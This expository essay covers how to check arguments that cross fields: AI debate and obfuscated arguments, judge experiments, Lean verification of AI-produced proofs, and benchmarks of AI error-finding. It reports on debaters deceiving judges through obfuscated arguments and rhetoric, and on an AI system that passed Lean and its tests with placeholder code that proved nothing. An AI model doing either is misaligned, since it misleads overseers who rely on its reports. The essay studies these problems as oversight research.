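Bob's strategy in the primes example requires him to know where Alice's mistake is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which both sides know the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, but finding them is far beyond any known method. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can pick some number X and claim, separately, that there are no factors below X and that there are none above it. At least one of these claims is false. To say which, the honest debater would need some information about where the factors are, and repeating this for smaller and smaller ranges would amount to finding them.

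Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, who could see that it relies on a notoriously hard problem. They found more worrying evidence in physics puzzles, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. To build one, a dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make, that would support the desired answer, and that has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the argument contains several false premises scattered among true ones, and the debater doesn't need to know which are which.

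The honest debater can reply only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step checked is correct. Some of the honest physics arguments had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument tree filled in. Because doubts add up over many steps, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

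They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search could find its flaws, either because the argument is still small enough for such a search or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. For example, suppose a judge checks 20 randomly chosen steps of a 1,000-step argument. If a single bad step is enough to ruin the argument, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. If it takes 100 bad steps, the judge has about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

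This favours convergent arguments over chains. The water report is a chain, but it has only nine main steps, so the city can have somebody look at each one. Obfuscation is mainly a problem when arguments are long and difficult, so it would become serious for the city if the AI system defended each seam with a separate long argument.

### Putting probabilities on the pieces

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice must then pick one and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to it. At the end, a human judge settles a small question. Throughout, Alice gains only if she is right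 about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error is large.

Suppose Alice has made ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice divides that subclaim into ten more in the same way, his next estimate is off by about one point. So she gains very little by building the obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can, on average, avoid losing to any dishonest Alice without doing vastly more computation than her.

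But Bob can also defeat a good argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many of its subclaims. An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make only a small difference to the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

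Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. Each favourable study would therefore need a 25% chance of being wrong before the majority could be certain to flip, so ρ is 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

In a chain, ρ equals the number of steps. If each of nine steps has a 5% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion fails 45% of the time, which is the worst case under Adams's rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a protocol that takes less work than checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, which is never true of a chain. An argument like the water report could therefore lose even if it were sound, or need as much work as checking all of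 it. They accept such losses as the safe way to fail, since their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones if both are unstable.

The paper itself is a small example of how hard arguments are to check. An earlier version defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the proof and became co-authors on the revised version of July 2026.

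Ordinary debate also assumes that one of the two debaters is truthful. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for *robust* calculations, whose results would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgments behind them were wrong. A false result then requires many false judgments, so a checker who samples a few will probably find one. Before each question, the checker returns the AI system to the same saved state, so that it has no record of the other questions and can't tailor its answers to one another. In a demonstration with an image classifier, the checker needed about 76 judgments, although the largest calculation involved 67 million. A chain fails the robustness condition too, because one wrong judgment can change its result.

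### How judges do in practice

The theory assumes that debaters argue well and that judges can settle the final step. The newest experiments test how well real judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

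Before the debate, 41.3% of judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. In a comparison group, judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one side, and their accuracy hardly changed (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate therefore corrected some mistakes, but the judges' final accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%.

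Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped separate verdicts and weighted each by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). This fits the experiments on hidden profiles, in which discussion often helped little.

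Results with AI judges are less consistent. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models are now old. On panels of copies of one model, judges tended to switch to the majority's answer, and judges that were right switched more often than those that were wrong. On panels of different models, judges that were wrong switched more often.

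Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge checked the solution much less often after the critic gave its opinion. The judge relied on that opinion instead, much as members of funding panels defer to a colleague who knows the subject. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the same problem could plausibly arise where two disciplines meet, because each specialist is already in the habit of deferring to the other.

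Judges of different ability may also need different formats. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

Skilful presentation can sway judges whichever side is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The devices moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only the debates in which the device swayed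 at least one AI judge, so they were testing unusually effective rhetoric. The estimated effect of jargon alone was 7.2 points, which could have been due to chance. Jargon is still a particular concern in arguments that span disciplines, because a judge from outside a field will find it hard to tell whether a technical term adds anything.

Short turns could make this worse. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words a turn, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models, allowed 150. That is enough to point out a wrong date, but it may be too little to explain to an economist why a concentration at the treatment works is a poor guide to the dose at the tap.

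None of these experiments used an argument that crossed several fields and had a known fault where two of them meet, so they don't show how often debate finds such faults. Elasky and colleagues did find that a single critique gave almost all the benefit of a longer debate. This suggests that the city could ask a second AI system for just one critique of the water report and send each objection to the specialists in the two fields it concerns. The specialists should have to say how they checked the objection, since otherwise they may accept it without checking.

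## Does machine-checked proof solve the problem in mathematics?

A mathematical proof is a chain argument, so a single bad step can ruin it. Mathematicians have often divided a long proof among several referees because no one could check all of it alone, and they now have software that checks every step. An end-to-end check should therefore be more feasible in mathematics than in other fields.

### Three proofs that referees struggled with

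In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The editor divided the manuscript, about 200 pages long, among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, spent the summer on a single chapter and emailed Wiles whenever a step was unclear. Wiles could answer every question except one, about a construction that turned out not to do what the proof needed. He and Richard Taylor found a way round the problem only in September 1994. Dividing up the proof had worked, but this was a favourable case, because the gap lay inside one chapter and the referee checking that chapter was an expert who could question Wiles.

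The classification of finite simple groups went less well. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers, and the classification is a complete list of them. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, declared it complete in the early 1980s. But the only treatment of one case, the "quasithin" groups, was a manuscript of some 800 pages that its author had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with about 1,200 pages. For roughly twenty years, mathematicians in other areas used the classification as an established theorem, and most of them had no way to tell that part of the proof was missing.

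The Kepler conjecture is the claim that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales submitted a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and a large body of computer calculations. After about four years, the twelve referees ran out of energy. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof so that software could check it. This took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

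### The unit distance disproof

The main difficulty with those proofs was their length. A proof from May 2026 is a better test of breadth, because it is short and joins two fields. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, if the largest possible number of pairs is written as a power of n, the exponent should approach 1 as n grows. OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture and that outside mathematicians had checked the proof.

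Nine of them published a simplified version with their comments, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In it, the power stays above 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This barely improves on the grid, but any fixed amount above 1 refutes the conjecture.

The question comes from discrete geometry, but the answer uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. The geometric half starts with a lattice, a regular grid of points, in a space with many coordinates, each of which is itself a point in a plane. Suppose the lattice contains many special points that lie exactly one unit from the origin in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate of each lattice point inside a suitable box gives a set of points in an ordinary plane. Two of these points are exactly one unit apart if the lattice points they came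 from differ by a special point.

The other half has to supply lattices with enough special points. It builds them from an infinite sequence of larger and larger number systems, which mathematicians have known how to construct since the 1960s. The model's new idea was to use such a sequence, whereas earlier attempts to generalise Erdős's grid had mostly used a single number system.

An inequality connects the two halves of the argument. Let u measure how many special points a lattice has, and v how skewed it is. The geometry works if u stays more than 36/π (about 11.5) times v as the number of coordinates grows. A geometer can see why this condition is enough, and a number theorist can see whether the lattices meet it. The connection doesn't depend on anything either of them takes for granted. In the water report, by contrast, nobody had written down what must be true for a concentration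 at the treatment works to serve as a dose.

Nine mathematicians verified the proof as a group, but this does not mean that each of them checked it from end to end. Daniel Litt says that OpenAI asked him to check the proof because he knew the number theory, and that he was soon convinced, though he had little experience of the unit distance problem. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist, had heard Erdős lecture on the problem many times, while Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never come across it before. Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail.

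Still, several members of the group could probably follow the whole argument. The geometric half takes about a page and needs little specialist knowledge, so a number theorist can follow it too. Victor Wang notes that the complete proof takes a few pages and assumes about a year of graduate study in number theory. He thinks people would have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer.

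Wood also warns against generalising from this success, because that ignores all the times an AI system has wrongly claimed to have a proof. She thinks it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

### How software checks a seam

A proof assistant removes the need for one person to read both halves. Hales describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from many areas of mathematics, all written in the same language.

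To use a theorem in Lean, an author has to prove that each of its conditions holds. Suppose a number theorist has proved that certain lattices have property P, and a geometer has proved a theorem about lattices with property Q. To apply the geometer's theorem to the number theorist's lattices, an author must give Lean a proof that P implies Q, even if everyone involved thinks the connection is obvious. A small program called the kernel checks that proof in the same way as every other step, whichever fields the two theorems come from.

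This requires both fields to be in the language already, and much of the number theory for the unit distance disproof was not. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a failed attempt by an AI system that had to prove everything, including known results. The system represented a number system by a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean and the system's automatic tests accepted this number theory code, although it proved nothing real. But the attempt never reached the final theorem, because the later geometric steps needed objects with properties that the dummy did not have.

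*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a successful formalisation in 14,831 lines. The formalisation assumes two earlier results from number theory, whose statements the researchers compared by hand with the published sources. A separate version by an AI system called Aleph Prover assumes the same two. *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH* (2026) then built on Aleph Prover's version to prove a further lemma. That lemma still depends on both assumptions and a third, all listed by name. In Lean, an assumption stays attached to every theorem that depends on it until somebody proves it, whereas the intelligence analysts who wrote about Iraq lost track of the doubts behind each other's conclusions.

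### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper for people to read. A written version exists, but it is about 60,000 pages long (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

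The proof also draws on a wide range of mathematics. After a very early look, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of deep connections between number theory and other areas. Alpöge himself has not mastered all of this mathematics. He published a short outline that experts in the field could not understand. One of them told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

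In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued the day after the release, answers all four.

| Buzzard's question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
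|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match what people mean by the theorem? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them the same |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

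Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One checker accepted 1,468,418 declarations (definitions and theorems) in just over three minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, which comes from the same company as the AI model behind the proof. The checkers are ordinary programs and other people got the same results, so the verdict doesn't depend on Claude's opinion.

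No team of referees could have done this by dividing up the work. Suppose people had checked the 1,468,418 declarations so carefully that each had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake. If the proof needed every declaration and mistakes were independent, the chance that it contained no mistakes would be about 23%.

The Riemann hypothesis is now proved, although no person has followed the proof. For a theorem like this one, software has done the end-to-end check that specialists could not.

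### What people still have to check

Software cannot settle the first of Buzzard's four questions. He illustrates it with a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows a, b and c to be zero. The statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, and the error would show up only when somebody tried to prove it. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove than the intended one are more dangerous.

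The work of checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof. Once Mathlib has defined the zeta function, the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line: if the function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. A number theorist who has learned some Lean can compare that line with a textbook.

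The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. These include definitions of the exceptional groups on the list, and Buzzard has not met anybody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning works for some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list and the theorem would probably be false. But a definition that was too broad could let extra groups onto the list, which would make the theorem weaker but still provable.

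A simpler mistake is to assume that the Lean code published with a paper proves the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this. A reader who takes "checked in Lean" to cover the whole paper makes the same mistake as the city official who sees five signatures and assumes that somebody checked how the parts fit together.

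### Can people rely on Lean?

A flaw in Lean could make all of its checks unreliable, so mathematicians have examined both its logic and its code. Most mathematicians learn that their subject rests on set theory, but Lean uses a different foundation called type theory. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate set theory into a system of the kind Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that system back into set theory with some extra axioms. A contradiction in one would therefore mean a contradiction in a system closely related to the other.

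Mistakes in the proof checker's code are a more practical concern. For years people found very few bugs that could have let a false proof through, but *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI system do this without being told to.

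The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers and hope that they do not share a bug. Together they form a convergent argument, with the usual weakness that the programmers may misunderstand the same point in the same way. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. With this many independent checks, a mistake in Lean is now much less likely to cause trouble than a mismatch between the formal statement and what people think it means.

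### A correct theorem and an unchecked paper

A paper may also come with a Lean proof of exactly the right theorem and still contain an argument that nobody has checked. In a simple example from *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified the theorem without checking the written argument.

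Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI published a written paper and a Lean version, and Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ.

One difference between the paper and the Lean code is in an estimate of how smooth an equation's solution is, given the smoothness of the input function. Mathematicians measure smoothness by how many times they can differentiate a function and still bound the result. In the paper, bounding m derivatives of the solution requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest estimates in the code require m + 5. Both arguments add up an infinite series, but the code uses one whose terms shrink faster, which requires the extra derivative. The code therefore proves a slightly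 weaker estimate than the paper claims. It also replaces a later bound on the effect of pressure with a different bound, proved by a different method.

None of this affects the theorem, since the Lean proof reaches it with its own estimates. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs the same refereeing as any other paper, because the Lean code does not guarantee that it is right. They say explicitly that they are not claiming it is wrong.

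That matters because other researchers often borrow an intermediate result rather than the main theorem. Suppose an engineer hears that the paper was "verified in Lean" and takes the smoothness estimate from it. The engineer would be relying on the four-derivative version, which no software has checked. To be safe, the engineer would have to take the estimate from the code, which few people outside mathematics can read.

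Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result applies to methods that must work for every possible text, including very ambiguous ones. People can still compare one paper with its code, estimate by estimate, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### Does anybody know the theorem?

In Hardwig's account of trust, a chain of people who rely on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. For the Riemann hypothesis, the chain ends with a computer. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a result because Lean has accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such results, but does not claim to know them until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

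Outsiders can repeat its work, though, which is unusual for an authority. Sutherland gives instructions for running the whole check on a machine with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. Someone who runs it won't understand the argument any better for it, but no longer has to take a number theorist's word that the argument is correct. Outsiders can't check a toxicologist's judgement this way. They can also use the theorem in another formal proof without understanding how it was proved, which is close to what Nguyen hoped modules would make possible.

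The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should also be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, the Riemann hypothesis has not yet been proved. This is a fair complaint about what mathematicians have learned so far, but it gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. Understanding also has some value for checking, because when a later unformalised argument borrows the proof's ideas, only someone who understands them will notice a misuse.

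### Why the water report is different

Friedman recalls that Descartes wanted to accept nothing he could possibly doubt, but knew this was impractical for most questions about the world, because people learn about it through their senses. Mathematicians can be that strict because their objects are abstract. The city's chemist starts from measurements, which can be wrong, and the toxicologist has to judge how far a result in rats applies to people. A proof assistant can't check whether either premise is true.

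Somebody could still write the water report in Lean, with each finding and each seam as an assumption. Lean could then confirm that the advice follows from these nine assumptions, but the city would have no better reason to believe any of them. The unit distance formalisations also rested on assumptions, but those were published theorems that somebody had already proved.

The exercise would at least stop anyone from leaving out a seam by accident. To conclude that fewer residents will fall ill, the formal version would need an assumption that the new disinfectant does not harm them in some other way. The corrosion engineer might read that line and think of the metal in the pipes. But the author could avoid the assumption by defining "illness" to mean illness caused by by-products. Lean would accept the proof, and the engineer would see nothing to object to. Buzzard's first question applies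 here too, but to nearly every word in the report.

Mathematicians have some protection against this because their fields share a vocabulary. A prime number is the same thing to a geometer as to a number theorist, so Mathlib needs to define it only once. Chemistry, toxicology and economics share no such library. A "dose" can be the amount of a substance that a person swallows or the amount the body absorbs, so two specialists may use the word correctly and mean different things. Before they could write a shared definition, they would have to discuss the question that the water report left out.

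A further difficulty is defeaters, which are facts that overturn a conclusion without contradicting the findings behind it. The metal in the pipes does this to the city's advice, but no new fact can stop a theorem from following from its assumptions. To turn the report into a proof, somebody would have to list everything that could go wrong, and they would probably leave out the metal.

Formal checking can help with the mathematical parts of an empirical argument. Ord and colleagues divide such an argument into theory, model and calculations, and formal checking could cover the calculations but not whether the theory and model are adequate. A program that tracks units could have caught the mismatch that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter. At Sally Clark's trial, formalizing the calculation would have required stating the assumption of independence openly, where the defence could have challenged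 it.

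## Can AI systems check the steps between fields?

Nobody on the city's panel can vouch for the four steps between fields in the water report, but an AI model that has read the literature of both chemistry and toxicology can check whether the concentration the chemist measured is the dose the toxicologist needs. It can also look for problems between fields that the report doesn't connect, such as corrosion and toxicology.

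Sometimes the missing fact has already been published. The federal manual warned about lead before Washington changed its water disinfectant, and an AI checker with access to the manual could have cited that warning as an objection to the plan.

An AI system can have the information for both halves of a problem and still fail to combine it. The "AI scientist" Kosmos was right less often when it combined sources than when it relied on one, and an AI system used to check arguments across fields might have the same weakness.

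### Masullo's draft proof

On 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original claim to a large family of similar functions. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

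The Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026), in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开*, reports three problems in a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One important calculation might be wrong, an inference elsewhere did not hold, and there was only placeholder text where the final conclusion should have been.

Brian Conrad, Masullo's former supervisor, had been reading the manuscript for months, so eight hours is impressively fast. But Masullo had worked on the proof for about 12 years, planned to spend roughly another year revising it, and already knew it contained many errors. Vakil had posted it early only because of Alpöge's announcement. Conrad may have known about some of the same problems, and anybody who reached the placeholder could see the ending was missing. The episode is good evidence that mathematicians with AI models can quickly find some faults in a very long argument, but it doesn't show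 how many faults they missed or how many false alarms they had to discard.

### How many errors do AI checkers find?

Researchers can measure an AI system's recall and precision by giving it papers with known errors. Recall is the share of those errors that the system finds, and precision is the share of its objections that match one of them.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 91 real errors in 83 papers, covering ten fields from mathematics to medicine. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors (recall), and 6.1% of the errors it reported matched those in the benchmark (precision).

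That precision may be an underestimate, because it counts any objection outside the list as false. Son and colleagues thought models rarely found real errors that were not on the list. But *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* reports that GPT-5 raised 196 possible inconsistencies in 50 research papers, and that 136 of them (69%) were real ones the authors had missed.

Later systems have done much better on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Google's tool, which has the same model examine each part of a paper at length, found 89.7%. Some of the improvement over o3 comes from more lenient marking, since Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description of an error.

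Confirmed errors are scarce, so most researchers insert errors themselves. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models alter machine-learning papers so that a key claim no longer held. They discarded any error that the same model could find again after inserting it, which left 713 difficult ones.

Three newer studies also planted errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted them in papers from eight subject classes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, often by deleting something that readers needed. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into papers on astrophysics and machine learning.

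| Test | Papers | Errors | Best recall by one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Ten fields | 91 real | 21.1% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Mathematics and computer science | 29 real | 89.7% |
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | 713 planted | 39.1%, with ten guesses per paper |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight subject classes | Planted | 71.6% |
| Litvak | Psychology | 100 planted | 71% |
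| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 177 planted | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 180 planted | 81.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the errors differ in difficulty. Stronger models have appeared since, so current systems probably find more. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Imitation* that human raters examined a sample of 50 contradictions that AI had written into papers and thought 34% did not fit the sentences around them.

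Results also depend heavily on the instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and fetch papers. When they asked only for a referee's report, it found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions on what to check and how, it found 61.0%. A city that asked an AI system to "review the water report" might therefore get a much poorer check than the system could provide.

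### Errors between sections and between papers

None of these studies planted an error in how a result from one field was used in another, and some of their rules would have excluded such an error. Son and colleagues dropped errors that couldn't be detected without outside material, and Xi and colleagues required every planted error to be detectable from the text alone. Someone reading only the water report can't discover the metal in the pipes, so that fault would not have qualified for either benchmark.

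Several studies come closer by examining errors that span distant parts of a paper. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates errors visible within one section from those that require reasoning across sections to detect.

In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the stronger systems caught an average of 53.5% of typos and repeated words in astrophysics papers, but only 41.0% of a group of errors that included disagreements between a paper's methods and its results. The gap was wider in machine-learning papers, where they caught 71.1% and 45.2%. The same systems caught 69.3% of blatant contradictions between the abstract and the body in astrophysics papers and 80.7% in machine-learning papers, so the distance between conflicting passages does not by itself make an error hard to find.

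In a study by Teo and colleagues, AI reviewers also caught fewer contradictions that were further from a paper's main claims. The researchers mapped how the statements in each of 257 papers on AI supported one another, then inserted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the main claims. The assumption that residents swallow the concentration measured at the treatment works could easily be far from an argument's main claims, perhaps in a sentence about methods.

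Weaker models can do very badly at this. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors, many of them contradictions between an early section and the results. Two older open models caught 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper under review.

Of the errors in these tests, citation errors are probably the most like a faulty step between fields. A paper may cite a result but drop one of its conditions, which can also happen when a result is carried from one field to another. In the astrophysics papers, most systems caught fewer citation errors than errors of any other kind. SKEPTHICAL, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, caught the most, at 46.7%. It has to open the cited paper for each claim it checks. No other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have fetched the cited papers too, but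 it never did.

Opening the sources gave no clear advantage on machine-learning papers, apparently because the models' existing knowledge covered that literature better. When SKEPTHICAL's citation checker missed an error, it was usually because it had never selected the claim for checking. The city could avoid that failure by listing the four steps between fields itself and requiring the AI checker to consult the original source on both sides of each step.

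Missing information is even harder for AI systems to detect. Together, the eleven systems in Litvak's test missed seven errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The water report has the same kind of fault in its steps between fields, where it leaves out information about pipes, taps and kettles.

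### A false account made of true statements

Many automatic fact-checkers split a text into small statements, compare each with a source and combine the verdicts. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested whether such checkers can detect a text that misleads even though each statement in it is true. In one of their examples, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a writer mentions the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence.

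Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 examples based on summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote them up as a smooth story in the new order. The stories had four levels of difficulty, and the order of events in the hardest ones differed only slightly from the original. People checked a sample and confirmed that nearly all the stories in it kept the original events but changed the meaning.

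The scores below give the chance that a checker rates a true account above a false one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | What it examines | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore, using GPT-4o mini | One small fact at a time | 50.45% |
| SummaC-ZS | One sentence at a time | 51.62% |
| SummaC-Conv | One sentence at a time | 55.85% |
| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | The whole account | 63.49% |
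| GPT-4o mini | The whole account | 64.23% |

Measures of word overlap scored about 54%, and the other language models scored between 49.66% and 60.67%. All these models are old and most are small, so a current model given the whole account would probably do much better. The two uses of GPT-4o mini make a more telling comparison, because it was little better than guessing when given one fact at a time. A stronger model would not fix that problem, since even a perfect checker of single facts will approve them all if each one is true.

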